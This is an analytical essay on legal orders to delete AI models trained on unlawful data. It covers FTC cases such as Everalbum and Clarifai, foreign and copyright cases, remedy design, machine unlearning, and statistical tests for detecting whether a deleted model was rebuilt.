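The usual wording comes from the Everalbum order and covers "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the disputed data. WW and Edmodo agreed to nearly the same words. None of these orders defines "model" or "algorithm" or mentions checkpoints, training code, settings or logs. The table gives the most natural reading of this wording and of the broader Cambridge Analytica order.

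| What the company still has | Usual wording | Cambridge Analytica wording |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint from after the disputed data entered training | Covered | Covered |
| Checkpoint from before then | Not covered | Not covered |
| Optimiser state without the weights | Unclear | Covered |
| Stored outputs of the deleted model | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Settings chosen in experiments on the disputed data | Unclear | Probably covered |
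| General training code | Not covered | Not covered |
| Undisputed data | Not covered | Not covered |

A late checkpoint is a usable model, so it very likely counts as one developed partly with the disputed data. Fine-tuned versions and rejected candidates count for the same reason. A company that deleted its release file but kept the last checkpoint would therefore almost certainly breach the order, even though the order doesn't contain the word "checkpoint".

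It is harder to tell whether the order covers code, because "algorithm" has two meanings. People often use it as a synonym for "model", but Wilf-Townsend points out that in machine learning it usually also includes the procedure that produces a model. A training program is an algorithm in this broader sense, but the order covers only algorithms developed using the disputed data. Engineers usually write training code to work with any suitable dataset, and take much of it from public libraries, so the company can keep it.

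Settings may be more closely connected to the data. If engineers tried four learning rates on unlawfully collected photos and picked the best, the chosen number is information that came partly from the photos, so the Cambridge Analytica wording appears to cover it. Under the usual wording, a lawyer would have to argue that the number is part of an algorithm.

Training a new model on the old one's outputs raises a similar problem. A company could use its old face-recognition model to label a new, lawful set of photos, then delete the old model and train a new one on the labels. The new model's training data would not include the disputed photos, but its labels would come from a model trained on them. Whether the company developed the new model "in part using" those photos depends on whether indirect use counts. The orders that cover derived data make it easier to argue that the company must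 delete the labels too.

Two orders also ban the companies from benefiting from the disputed data. The ban is permanent for Cambridge Analytica, but Edmodo may benefit if it obtains consent. Read literally, such a ban could cover what staff learned from the data, but the FTC could hardly enforce that.

### Everalbum replaced its model before the order

Everalbum is the clearest case of a company rebuilding what it had to delete. From 2015 it ran Ever, a photo storage app. In February 2017 it added a feature that used face recognition to group photos by the people in them, and turned it on for everyone. In May 2018 it began asking users in Texas, Illinois, Washington State and the European Union whether they wanted face recognition. That July, it published a help page implying that face recognition was off unless the user turned it on, which was untrue for users everywhere else until April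 2019. The FTC reported that when Everalbum asked all its users, about a quarter of those who made a choice turned the feature off.

The company also told people that closing their accounts would delete their photos, but it kept the photos until at least October 2019. Meanwhile, it developed face recognition by combining millions of customers' photos from the app with public datasets, and sold some of the resulting technology to other businesses under the name Paravision. The FTC's complaint listed four such uses of customers' photos, according to the Federal Register's *Everalbum, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2021).

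Everalbum closed the Ever app in August 2020. The following month, Paravision released a new face-recognition model that it said used no data from Ever users. The FTC announced the proposed settlement in January 2021, and the order became final on May 6. The deadline for destroying the old models was 90 days later, on August 4, about 11 months after the replacement was released. A Paravision representative told Biometric Update that the order reflected a change that had already taken place (*FTC declares facial recognition surveillance tech dangerous, warns against federal privacy pre-emption*).

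Paravision's customers could therefore switch to the new model long before the company had to delete the old one. Paravision still had its code, its engineers and the public datasets, and a face-recognition model takes far less computation to train than a large language model. The company also said that NIST, which tests face-recognition systems, had repeatedly rated it the most accurate provider from the United States, Britain and Europe, and that it expected to keep this position with the new model. It gave no figures comparing the two models and did not say whether its engineers had used the old one to label or check the new training data.

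If Paravision's account is accurate, the people in the photos still got much of what they could reasonably want. The company sold a model that did not depend on their pictures, and it had to destroy the models that did. It built the replacement before the FTC finished its case, but it may have done so because it expected an order, so the timing doesn't show that it would have replaced the old models without an investigation.

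Deletion was less effective as a punishment. Chopra wrote in a statement on the case that Everalbum had to forfeit the fruits of its deception, but called it unfortunate that the company paid no penalty. The FTC generally had no power to fine a company for a first offence of this kind, so losing the models was the main sanction. However, Everalbum had by then replaced the technology it was giving up.

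The order also had gaps. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required Everalbum to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, but allowed it to keep everyone else's. Everalbum needed those users' express consent before training on their photos again. The order bound the company, its successors and people acting together with it, but did not require Everalbum to recall old models from Paravision's business customers.

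In May 2022, a year after the order, Everalbum had to send the FTC a detailed report on how it had complied. The World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to publish the report so that people wouldn't have to request it under freedom-of-information law. The FTC agreed to publish everything except trade secrets and confidential information, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*. The report is the company's own sworn account. FTC staff may inspect records and interview employees, but the order doesn't require an independent expert to check that the models were deleted.

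### Clarifai deleted its models without an order

In 2014, Matthew Zeiler, the founder of the AI company Clarifai, asked the dating site OkCupid for training data. Some of OkCupid's executives had invested in Clarifai. OkCupid gave Clarifai nearly three million users' photos, along with location and demographic data, without telling the users or restricting what Clarifai could do with them. Clarifai used the data to train face-recognition models.

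The FTC began investigating after a newspaper report in 2019 and settled with OkCupid and its parent company, Match Group, on March 30, 2026. The companies promised not to misrepresent their data practices for 20 years. They paid nothing, and the settlement did not require anyone to delete data or models. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing.

Clarifai deleted the material anyway. Reuters reported in *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* that Clarifai certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted the data. On April 16 it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who had criticised the settlement, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data and had not shared the data. As Reuters describes it, the formal certification covered the data, while the assurance about the models went to Trahan's office.

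Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) adds that nobody outside the company knows whether related models still exist elsewhere, for example because Clarifai licensed them to a customer. Even if everything Clarifai told Trahan is true, the company had up to 12 years to use the models and to build better ones with what it learned. A face-recognition model from 2014 would have had little commercial value by 2026.

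The OkCupid settlement may mark a change in FTC policy. On the day the FTC released it, Commissioner Mark Meador said at a conference that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". He added that all options remained available but that a remedy had to solve the problem. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, note that the FTC also required no deletion in a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy. Two settlements and a conference remark are thin evidence of a lasting change, but they contrast with the policy under Khan, when privacy settlements often required deletion.

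### Regulators outside the United States

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, said in its Opinion 28/2024 on AI models that these regulators can order a model's deletion. If a developer has trained a model on personal data unlawfully, the regulator can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the use of the data or order the erasure of the unlawful part of the dataset. If erasing only that part isn't possible, the regulator can order the developer to delete the whole dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate.

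The Board therefore treats the dataset and the model as separate targets, and deletion of either as close to a last resort. It also says that if the developer has made the model truly anonymous, so that nobody can get personal data out of it, unlawful training doesn't by itself make later use of the model unlawful. The FTC's usual wording has no such exception, because it depends on how the company developed the model, not on what the model still contains.

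In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered Alipay to destroy a model that scored how likely customers were to have too little money for a payment. Alipay had built the model with data on about 40 million users, which the payment company KakaoPay had sent it without their consent. The regulator also fined KakaoPay. The destruction order applied to the company that had received the data, whereas in the OkCupid case the FTC settled only with the company that had supplied it.

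In an earlier Korean case, Scatter Lab trained Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a young woman, on private messages that people had submitted to another of its apps. It withdrew the chatbot in January 2021 after public protests and said it would discard the database and the conversation model. It released a new version to the public in October 2022. Like Everalbum, Scatter Lab gave up its model and then offered a replacement under the same business, though its customers had to wait about 21 months.

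### Copyright claims against generative models

Private plaintiffs have asked for more than the FTC, whose orders generally require deletion only of the disputed data. In December 2023, the New York Times sued OpenAI for training language models on its articles without permission. Among other things, it asked the court to order the destruction of all GPT or other language models, and all training sets, that incorporate its work. Many training sets mix text from millions of sources, so destroying a whole set would remove much material that the Times has no rights to, and OpenAI would have to assemble a new one before it could retrain.

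The Times relies on a section of the US Copyright Act that lets courts order the destruction of articles used to make unlawful copies. Wilf-Townsend cites a count by the law professor Pamela Samuelson, who found in early 2024 that four of 16 copyright complaints about generative AI explicitly asked for the destruction of models. Texas also asked for model deletion in a suit against Meta over face recognition, which Meta settled for $1.4 billion in 2024.

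The largest copyright settlement so far does not require the developer to delete or retrain any model. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per book, to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files. In June, the judge had ruled that training on the books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not, so the remaining dispute was about the files.

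Unlike an order to delete only a model's weights, the Anthropic settlement removes a source of training data and leaves the finished models in service. Anthropic can also replace the data by buying the same books and scanning them, which the judge had found lawful.

When Wilf-Townsend wrote in 2025, no court had ruled on whether model deletion was an appropriate remedy, for generative models or any others. In one of several later rulings on related questions, a US appeals court ruled against a defunct legal research start-up in a dispute over Westlaw's content, but stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

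Two European courts disagreed in November 2025 about whether a model's weights can be an unlawful copy. The High Court in London ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photos used to train it, because its weights did not store them. A week later, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics, because the models had memorised the words and could reproduce them. The court ordered OpenAI to stop infringing and to pay damages, but not to destroy a model. A plaintiff could use the Munich court's reasoning to ask for the weights to be deleted as copies in their own right, but under the London court's reasoning would need some other legal ground, such as the model's role in producing unlawful copies.

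## Must a deletion remedy also cover data, checkpoints and code?

Deleting only the finished weights achieves little if the developer keeps a late checkpoint, so an effective deletion remedy has to cover every usable copy of the model. It usually has to cover the disputed data too. Whether it should also cover early checkpoints, lawful data and code depends on whether the regulator or plaintiff wants to end a continuing harm, take away an unlawful gain, deter other companies or restore fair competition.

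Suppose a developer trained a model the size of Olmo 3 Think on 5.5 trillion tokens and took 55 billion of them (1%) from a private medical forum without permission. The developer shuffled the forum posts throughout the training run. It still has the other 99% of the data, the code, the logs and 1,024 chips, so it can train a lawful replacement in about 51 days. At $2 per chip-hour, reserving the chips for that long costs about $2.5 million.

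| Purpose | What would defeat it if it survived | What deleting the model and the posts achieves in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the harm | Copies, late checkpoints, fine-tuned versions, the forum posts | Works if the model reveals posts, but not if the harm comes from its general abilities |
| Removing the gain | The same, plus outputs used to train a successor | Removes the model, but not past profits or the saved licence fee |
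| Deterring others | Anything that makes retraining cheap, including lawful data and code | Costs the developer $2.5 million and possibly no sales |
| Restoring competition | Anything that makes retraining fast, plus customers won during the lead | Keeps the developer out of the market for 51 days at most |

### Ending a continuing harm

Deleting only the forum posts would leave the harm in place, because a model can repeat parts of its training data. Wilf-Townsend cites an experiment in which Google researchers extracted over 10,000 verbatim training examples from ChatGPT. Someone might similarly get the model to repeat a forum post that gives the writer's name and illness. The order therefore has to cover every version of the model that was trained on the posts. Since the posts were spread through the whole training run, this includes nearly all the checkpoints, the fine-tuned versions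 and the rejected candidates. The order also has to cover the posts themselves, or they could be used to train the next model.

The developer can keep the code, since it contains no posts. The developer can also keep the other 99% of the data after searching it for copies of posts, which other websites may have quoted. Stored answers are mostly harmless, except for any that repeat a post.

Some harms don't depend on particular records. Wilf-Townsend points out that a model can infer things people would rather keep private, such as their health or sexual orientation, even if their own data was never in the training set. If the complaint is that insurers use the model to guess who is ill from how people write, a replacement trained on the lawful 99% of the data will probably guess almost as well. Deleting the code as well would only delay the replacement. The regulator would do better to forbid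 that use of the model.

The law professor Christina Lee builds a larger argument on this distinction in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*. According to Margot Kaminski's 2025 review in the online journal Jotwell, the article's central claim is that the FTC has been using "two distinct remedies that happen to share the same mechanics". One responds to how the company got its training data, while the other resembles a product recall and responds to what the model does to people. Lee sees a change from the first to the second in the Rite Aid case. The alleged wrong there was the unfair use of face recognition, not unlawful data collection, according to the episode summary for her interview on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Lee, 2026).

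A recall doesn't require proof that the manufacturer did anything wrong, only a pattern of hazardous defects in normal or foreseeable use. A regulator can start with a warning label or a minor repair and go on to stop production and require refunds. On this view, the regulator should ask whether repairing a harmful model, adding a warning or narrowing its permitted uses would protect people well enough. These are often more realistic alternatives than having no model at all. Lee accepts that removing a model entirely can be justified if the offence is egregious or the potential harm is great, but thinks that many cases won't meet that standard.

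Lee also discusses the supply chain. Suppose that a data broker took the forum posts and sold them to the developer as lawful, and that a hospital then built its appointment system on the model. Deletion would hurt the hospital and the developer but not the broker. A foundation model, which other companies adapt for their own products, can have thousands of such customers, many of which will be using it for purposes unrelated to the disputed data.

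### Removing an unlawful gain

Companies usually want data for what they can build with it, so an order that takes away only the data after training leaves them with most of what they wanted. Wilf-Townsend adds that a kept model can help to train its successor, and cites a face-analysis project in which researchers trained models on synthetic images made partly with models trained on real ones. In the example, the developer could have the old model write millions of medical questions and answers, delete that model on the last permitted day and train the replacement on what it wrote. An order meant to remove the developer's gain should therefore cover outputs that the developer keeps for training.

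It is less clear that the developer should lose the whole model. Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because any amount of unlawful data requires the deletion of every model trained on it. Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens, or 0.000009% of the 13 trillion on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. If including them had been unlawful, the usual wording would require OpenAI to destroy GPT-4. Yet nearly everything customers pay for, such as writing code and translating, would work just as well if the model had been trained without Shakespeare.

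Lawyers often defend model deletion by analogy with disgorgement, which makes a wrongdoer hand over its profits. But disgorgement covers only the net profit attributable to the wrong, and the claimant has to offer at least a reasonable approximation of it. We can write the gain roughly as

gain = (profit with the disputed data − profit from the best lawful alternative) + costs avoided

The best lawful alternative is a model trained on the other 99% of the data. A developer that retrains on that data ends up with the model it should have had in the first place. Regulators who act against unlawful data want the developer to rebuild lawfully, and the order makes it pay for the work a second time and wait for the result. This is the main reply to the complaint that deletion is pointless if the developer can rebuild. The developer can keep the code and the lawful data without defeating the order's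 purpose, because it didn't get them by breaking the law.

The gain depends on the quality of the data as well as the amount. The forum posts are about 47,000 times as long as Shakespeare's works, but a general-purpose model would perform almost as well without them, and the developer could replace them by repeating some of its better lawful documents. If half of the developer's revenue came from hospitals, however, the posts might account for much more than 1% of the profit.

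Wilf-Townsend suggests that judges first roughly estimate how much of a model's value comes from the unlawful data. If the data accounts for most of the value, as it probably did for Cambridge Analytica, deletion is usually appropriate. If it accounts for little, the judge should consider how culpable the company was, how much each side would suffer and whether a milder remedy would work. Kaminski objects that this brings back the valuation problems that made model deletion attractive, since a regulator that orders deletion doesn't have to put a price on anything. Wilf-Townsend answers that a rough estimate is often enough, because nobody needs an exact figure to see that one John Irving novel contributes little to GPT-4. But if the unlawful data makes up a specialised 1% of the training set, the two sides could argue about the estimate for months.

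When a landowner mistakenly builds over a boundary, courts often let the building stand and make the landowner pay for the strip of land, provided that the intrusion is small and removing it would be expensive. Wilf-Townsend would treat a model similarly if the unlawful data is a minor part of it, the developer had no reason to suspect a problem, retraining would be extremely expensive and the model is unlikely to cause the plaintiff much harm. Courts are much less lenient with a builder who knowingly crosses the boundary, and a developer that copied a private forum on purpose is in a similar position.

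The argument that deletion is disproportionate is weaker when retraining is cheap. If the developer can replace its model for $2.5 million, deletion costs it roughly that much plus any lost sales, not the full value of the model. The surviving data and code make deletion look futile, but they also keep the penalty from being excessive by letting the developer retrain. For a model like GPT-4.5, however, retraining would take about $400 million and four months. That is a heavy penalty for one novel, even though OpenAI would end up with an equivalent model. Customers would also have to adapt to any changes in the new model's behaviour.

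Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that deletion orders should cover more than data. They say a developer's real gain is avoiding the large expense of licensing or creating high-quality material, and that deleting the source files afterwards effectively turns a violation into a permanent commercial asset. They add that a promise to delete the data is worth even less if the training pipeline and derived checkpoints survive. They are right about late checkpoints, but their argument is much weaker for the pipeline. A program that sorts web pages works the same whether or not the forum was among them, so only the parts that engineers tuned on the forum's posts carry any unlawful gain.

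They also assume that training on copyrighted work without permission is itself infringement, which the judge in the Anthropic book case did not accept.

Deletion doesn't recover the profits the model has already earned or the licence fee the developer saved. A court has to order payment for those. *Unjust Enrichment as a Remedy for AI's Unauthorised Use of Protected Data* (Li and Jyh-An Lee, 2026) proposes doing this through the law of unjust enrichment, which focuses on recovering the benefit rather than proving wrongful conduct. Payment also transfers value to the people who were wronged, whereas deletion destroys it. In a private lawsuit, a plaintiff who wins a deletion order can accept money from the developer not to enforce it, so the model survives if it is worth more to the developer than its destruction is to the plaintiff. A public agency can't easily make the same bargain, because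 it would be taking money to let unlawful conduct continue.

### Deterring others

Deterrence gives the best argument for a wide order, because here every file that makes retraining cheaper weakens the remedy. A company that thinks only about money will take the data if

saving > *p* × (fine + retraining cost + days off the market × daily profit)

where *p* is the chance of getting caught. Suppose a licence for the forum posts would have cost $5 million, the model earns $200,000 a day and *p* is 30%. Under the FTC's usual 90-day deadline, our developer can train the replacement first and switch over without losing a day of sales. Its expected cost is 30% of $2.5 million, or $750,000, and taking the data pays. Even if the order took the old model out of service at once, the expected cost would rise only to $3.8 million.

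If the order also covered the code and the lawful data, and the developer needed another six months to replace them, the expected cost would be at least $14.6 million, which is plenty to deter. But an ordinary deletion order with a fine of just over $14 million would also be enough, without destroying anything lawful.

Destroying the lawful 99% of the data doesn't help the forum's users. It may hurt the people and publishers who licensed some of it, if the developer can't afford to pay them again. Much of the code comes from public libraries that the developer can quickly download again, so deleting it would mainly affect the parts its own engineers wrote and any other models that depend on them. Customers would also have to wait eight months for a replacement instead of switching to it at once.

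A remedy this severe also affects how lawsuits settle. Wilf-Townsend argues that if 500 words of unlawful text are enough to require deleting a company's main product, anyone with a small claim can demand a settlement based on what the company stands to lose instead of the harm done. Investors might then decline to fund useful models. Adding code and lawful data to the order would increase the potential loss further. There is a reasonable argument for penalties above the actual harm when many offenders escape, and the formula accounts for this by dividing by *p*, but that argument supports a specific multiple of the harm, not an unlimited penalty.

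Regulators rely on deletion partly because they can't always impose a fine. In 2021 the US Supreme Court held that the FTC can't recover money under the provision it had relied on for court injunctions. Wilf-Townsend argues that model deletion survives the ruling because it concerns future conduct and involves no payment. Kaminski suspects that the commissioners who promoted deletion may have been building a replacement for the powers they were losing. This would help to explain why the FTC ordered deletion more often after 2021, but not why it started doing so, since the Cambridge Analytica order came two years before the ruling. If Kaminski is right, the FTC is using deletion where a fine would work better, and Congress could solve more of the problem by restoring the FTC's power to recover money than the FTC could by adding code to its orders.

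### Restoring fair competition

Taking the data may also have let the developer release its model sooner. If negotiating a licence or finding other material would have taken four months, honest competitors lost sales during those months. Deleting the model gives them back 51 days at most, and may give them back nothing under the usual 90-day deadline.

Trade-secret law has dealt with this problem for decades, because people who learn a secret can't be made to forget it. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted in some form, sets out the rules for injunctions in section 2. A court can forbid someone to use a stolen secret. The ban normally ends when the information stops being secret, but the court can extend it for a reasonable period to remove the commercial advantage that the theft would otherwise bring. This advantage is called the head start, and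 a rough way to size it is

length of the ban ≈ time needed to develop the product lawfully − time actually taken

In *Lamb-Weston v. McCain Foods* (1991), a US appeals court upheld an eight-month ban on curly fries that McCain made with a blade design taken from its competitor. The ban left McCain's staff with their knowledge of how the blade worked. Utsunomiya and colleagues cite another appeals case, a 1990 dispute over cash-management software, and argue that the same reasoning applies to AI because unlawful data speeds up training and brings a product to market sooner.

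Section 2 also lets a court order practical steps to protect the secret, such as handing back stolen documents, which leaves the ban to deal with what people remember. A court could likewise order the AI developer to delete the forum posts and the models trained on them, and forbid it to sell a replacement for four months. Finishing a replacement early would gain the developer nothing, so it could keep its code and retrain whenever it liked, and nobody would have to decide whether a learning rate or an engineer's memory counts as an "algorithm".

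The rule protects secrets, so a court could apply it only by analogy to public web pages or customers' photos. It works poorly when the case takes much longer than the head start. Open-weight developers catch up in about four months, but lawsuits take years, so competitors may have caught up on their own by the time a judge rules. A ban that starts then can look arbitrary, even though the developer had the full benefit of its lead. The customers it won in the meantime, and the conversations it collected from them, may be worth more than the model, and money is again the better remedy for those gains.

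In exceptional cases, section 2 allows a court to let the use continue in return for a reasonable royalty, for no longer than the court could have banned the use. This can apply to a company that invested heavily before it had any reason to know about the theft, like the developer that bought the posts from a broker. Wilf-Townsend suggests a similar compulsory licence for copyright, under which the developer pays each time its model produces text close enough to the plaintiff's. This would be hard to run, because someone would have to decide whether 80% or 90% similarity is close enough and then count the outputs that qualify.

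Gal and Petit, in *Rebooting Digital Market Power*, consider more drastic measures for competition cases: making a company share what its algorithms have learned, subsidising its competitors or shutting it down temporarily. None of them has been tried in digital markets. A temporary shutdown delays the company as deletion does, but the court chooses how long the delay lasts and the model isn't destroyed. Sharing would help competitors more because they would get something they could use, but it would be a terrible remedy in the forum case because it would give more companies a model that can repeat people's medical histories.

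A ban on future development goes further than any of these. It applies to conduct, so it works no matter which files survive, and it can make sense where the activity itself is the problem, as with the five-year ban on Rite Aid's use of face recognition for surveillance. But it also stops lawful work. If the only complaint is about 1% of the data, a ban on training language models would prevent the developer from training one on the other 99%, as it should have done in the first place.

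### Removing the data's influence without retraining

If the aim is to remove what the model learned from the forum, the developer might be able to do that and keep the rest. Engineers call this machine unlearning. Many methods start by estimating how the weights would have turned out if the disputed example had never been there. For a model that has settled at its lowest average error on *n* examples, removing one of them changes the weights by approximately

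change ≈ (1/*n*) × *H*⁻¹ × *g*

where *g* is the slope of the model's error on that example and *H* is a table describing how the slopes change as the weights change. For some simple statistical models, the calculation is exact. For a model with 32 billion weights, *H* would have about 10²¹ entries, so engineers have to approximate it, and a large network never settles as neatly as the formula assumes.

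Approximate removal can leave some of the information behind. Achille and colleagues explain that many methods therefore add a little random noise to the weights to hide what remains. More noise hides more but makes the model worse. For large networks, the developer can't prove that the information is gone and has to test for it. Retraining takes the most computation, but it guarantees that the removed examples have no effect and gives the best model.

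Developers can also easily aim for the wrong result. A model that has forgotten a photo of a dog should still recognise the dog, because a model that had never seen the photo would. Similarly, the forum model should still be able to answer questions about diabetes. If the developer instead trains it to refuse whenever a certain patient's name comes up, the refusal reveals that the patient was in the data.

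Developers can make removal easier by planning for it. In one design, they divide the data into, say, 100 parts, train a separate small model on each and combine the answers. If all the forum posts are in one part, they delete that model and keep the other 99. If the posts are scattered across all the parts, as they are in our example, every model is affected and the design doesn't make removal easier. Achille and colleagues add that such systems take more storage, respond more slowly and may be less accurate than a single model trained on everything.

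Unlearning may be enough to end a harm if tests show that the model no longer reveals the posts. But Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that it can't undo a legal wrong, because the developer broke the law when it copied the data, and later changes to the model don't alter that. This is a good argument for making the developer pay, but a less convincing one for destroying the model. For the sake of argument, they assume perfect unlearning, after which the model gives every answer with the same probability as one retrained without the data. Such a model gives its owner no further advantage from the posts. The owner keeps the money and time it saved earlier, but deleting the weights wouldn't recover those either.

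In practice, unlearning is far from perfect. *Forget Me Not?*, by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, reviews attacks that recover supposedly forgotten data or at least show that it was in the training set. An attacker who has both the original model and the cleaned one can compare their answers to work out what the developer removed, so a leaked old checkpoint does extra damage. A model that has forgotten a fact can also still use it when someone supplies it in a prompt.

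Hutson and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a partial remedy and that regulators should match the severity of the measure to the harm, from targeted unlearning to deleting the whole model. They would use the exact methods for legally significant requests and cheaper filters for everyday safety. If full retraining would cost $400 million and the disputed data is one novel, the sensible choice is probably unlearning with a filter and a payment to the author. In the forum case, however, the posts are sensitive and retraining costs only $2.5 million, so a regulator could require a filter on the old model immediately and give the developer 51 days, plus some time for testing, to replace it.

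The sequence of deletions matters too. A developer needs the disputed examples to calculate *g* in the unlearning formula. If it retrains instead, it still needs at least a list of the posts to find copies in the rest of its data. An order to destroy every trace of the posts on the first day could therefore leave the developer unable to remove them properly from anything else.

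## Could an outsider tell that a deleted model had been rebuilt?

An outsider has a fair chance of noticing that a developer is retraining a large model, but almost no chance of finding a hidden copy. A hard disk holding a checkpoint can sit in a drawer, using no power. Retraining even Olmo 3 Think, by contrast, would occupy 1,024 chips for about 51 days, involve a team of engineers and show up in job logs and electricity bills.

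Once the developer deploys the new model, outsiders can examine the model itself. A model resumed from an old checkpoint starts with weights from the deleted model, while one retrained from scratch may share only the deleted model's training data, or the data and the order in which they were used.

### Testing for inherited weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights of two models to test whether they were trained from the same random starting weights. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, which are small calculations with their own weights. The order of the units is arbitrary, because an engineer can shuffle them, rearrange the connections to match and get the same answers from the model. If two models are trained separately, nothing makes unit 500 of one resemble unit 500 of the other. Fine-tuning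 changes a model's weights but normally leaves every unit in its place.

The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other. If *d*ᵢ is the difference in position between unit *i* and its partner, and *h* is the number of units, the rank correlation is

*r* = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*ᵢ² ÷ (*h* × (*h*² − 1))

The correlation is close to 1 if the units have kept their positions and close to 0 if the models are unrelated. The researchers convert it into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this high between unrelated models. An investigator who accepts only p-values below 0.001 will wrongly link one unrelated pair in a thousand.

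Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same 7-billion-weight design. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and they identified all 69, with p-values too small for a computer to store in the usual format. The developers of one related model had started from the original weights and trained on another 750 billion tokens.

A developer could defeat this version by shuffling the units, so the researchers designed a second test that uses two sets of weights from the same units. Anyone who shuffles one set has to shuffle the other in the same way or the model stops working. The test therefore matches one model's units to the other's twice, once with each set of weights, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It still linked a fine-tuned model to its original after the team replaced any one of its 32 main processing layers with a newly trained one. The second test has no mathematical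 guarantee against false alarms, but it worked as it should on the 141 unrelated pairs.

Zhu's team also trained two 7-billion-weight OLMo models from scratch on the same dataset, with different starting weights and a different data order. The second test gave p-values between 0.03 and 0.81 at four points in training, far above the values for related models. The test will therefore not link a deleted model to one retrained with new seeds, but it may well do so if the developer reuses the recorded starting weights. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes a similar fingerprint that comes from the random starting weights.

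The investigator needs the weights of both models, but the order has destroyed one set. A regulator could get round this by keeping a small piece of the original model before it is deleted. The second test works on one layer at a time, so two blocks of weights from a single layer should be enough. In a 7-billion-weight model, those blocks are little more than 1% of the total, and nobody can run a model with them alone.

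### Testing for the order of the training data

An investigator who doesn't have the suspect model's weights can send the model prompts. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that models memorize recent training text slightly better than older text. The test needs both a record of the original model's training order and the probabilities that the suspect model gives to that text. It calculates the rank correlation between each passage's position in training and how well the suspect predicts it. Subtracting an unrelated model's predictions removes most of the variation caused by some passages being easier to predict.

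The correlation is tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear over enough passages. The team tested over 40 models, with 1 to 12 billion weights, that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo base models. The p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. The three models with the weakest results had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so avoiding detection that way would mean accepting a similar loss in performance.

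The trace fades slowly with further training. With 64 million tokens of prompts, the test gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ for an OLMo model that had trained on 544 billion tokens after the recorded part of its training. For another that had trained on 2.3 trillion tokens after the recorded part, the test needed 256 million tokens of prompts to get below 10⁻⁴. It would therefore probably still detect that a developer had resumed from a checkpoint halfway through training.

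The test responds to the order of the training data, not to inherited weights. It revealed that one Pythia model had been trained on a different version of the dataset from the one listed in its documentation. It should also detect a model retrained from scratch in the recorded order. But if the developer reshuffles the documents, the correlation disappears, even if the documents themselves are unchanged.

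Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to trace a model from its published text alone. One method needs several hundred thousand tokens, far more than a few social media posts contain. Another needs only a few hundred, but the investigator has to retrain several copies of the original model from a late checkpoint on reshuffled data. In tests on very small models, the second method stopped working once the suspect model had been fine-tuned on as little as 1% of the original amount of training data.

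### Similar behaviour is weaker evidence

It is tempting to compare the models' answers and conclude that close agreement means one came from the other. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, show why this is unreliable. They gave 32 models the same 250 prompts, listed the 20 likeliest next tokens near the end of each model's calculation, and measured

overlap = tokens on both lists ÷ tokens on either list

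The average overlap was 0.48 for models trained separately on identical data, 0.39 for fine-tuned models and their originals, and 0.22 for models with no known relationship. The first two averages come from only three pairs each, and the ranges overlap. Still, retraining from scratch can produce as much similarity as inheriting the weights. Changing the order of the data made no detectable difference.

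Other methods have similar problems. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) assigned 163 models to their documented families with 59.5% accuracy, compared with 18.4% by chance. That accuracy may help an investigator decide where to look, but it is too low to prove a breach. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most existing tests use rule-of-thumb thresholds without statistical guarantees.

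Detailed comparisons with the old model can work better. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) could tell models apart by their text even when the training data was identical. Chang and colleagues' refusal tests could do this too, but a regulator could use such a test only if someone had recorded the old model's answers before it was deleted.

| How the developer made the new model | Inherited weights | Data order | Similar answers |
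|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned a hidden copy | Related | Related | Likely |
| Resumed from an early checkpoint | Probably related | Related, with enough prompts | Likely |
| Retrained with the old starting weights and data order | Probably related | Probably related | Likely |
| Retrained with new seeds | Unrelated | Unrelated | Likely |
| Trained a different base model on stored answers | Unrelated | Unknown | Possible |

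A "related" result doesn't by itself prove a breach. A developer may lawfully resume from a checkpoint that predates the disputed data, and the new model will still share weights with the deleted one. Similar answers prove even less if the developer was allowed to keep most of its data. In the medical forum example, a replacement trained on only the lawful 99% would also resemble the old model.

If the complaint is about data, the investigator has to find out whether the new model was trained on the disputed posts. Kuditipudi and colleagues describe an earlier method, dataset inference, which compares how well a model predicts its supposed training texts with how well it predicts similar texts it has never seen. For the comparison set, the forum could supply posts that the developer never obtained. If the model predicts the disputed posts noticeably better, it probably trained on them, whichever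 weights it started from. The comparison set has to stay private, because a developer could train on it to hide the difference.

### Proving what a model was trained on

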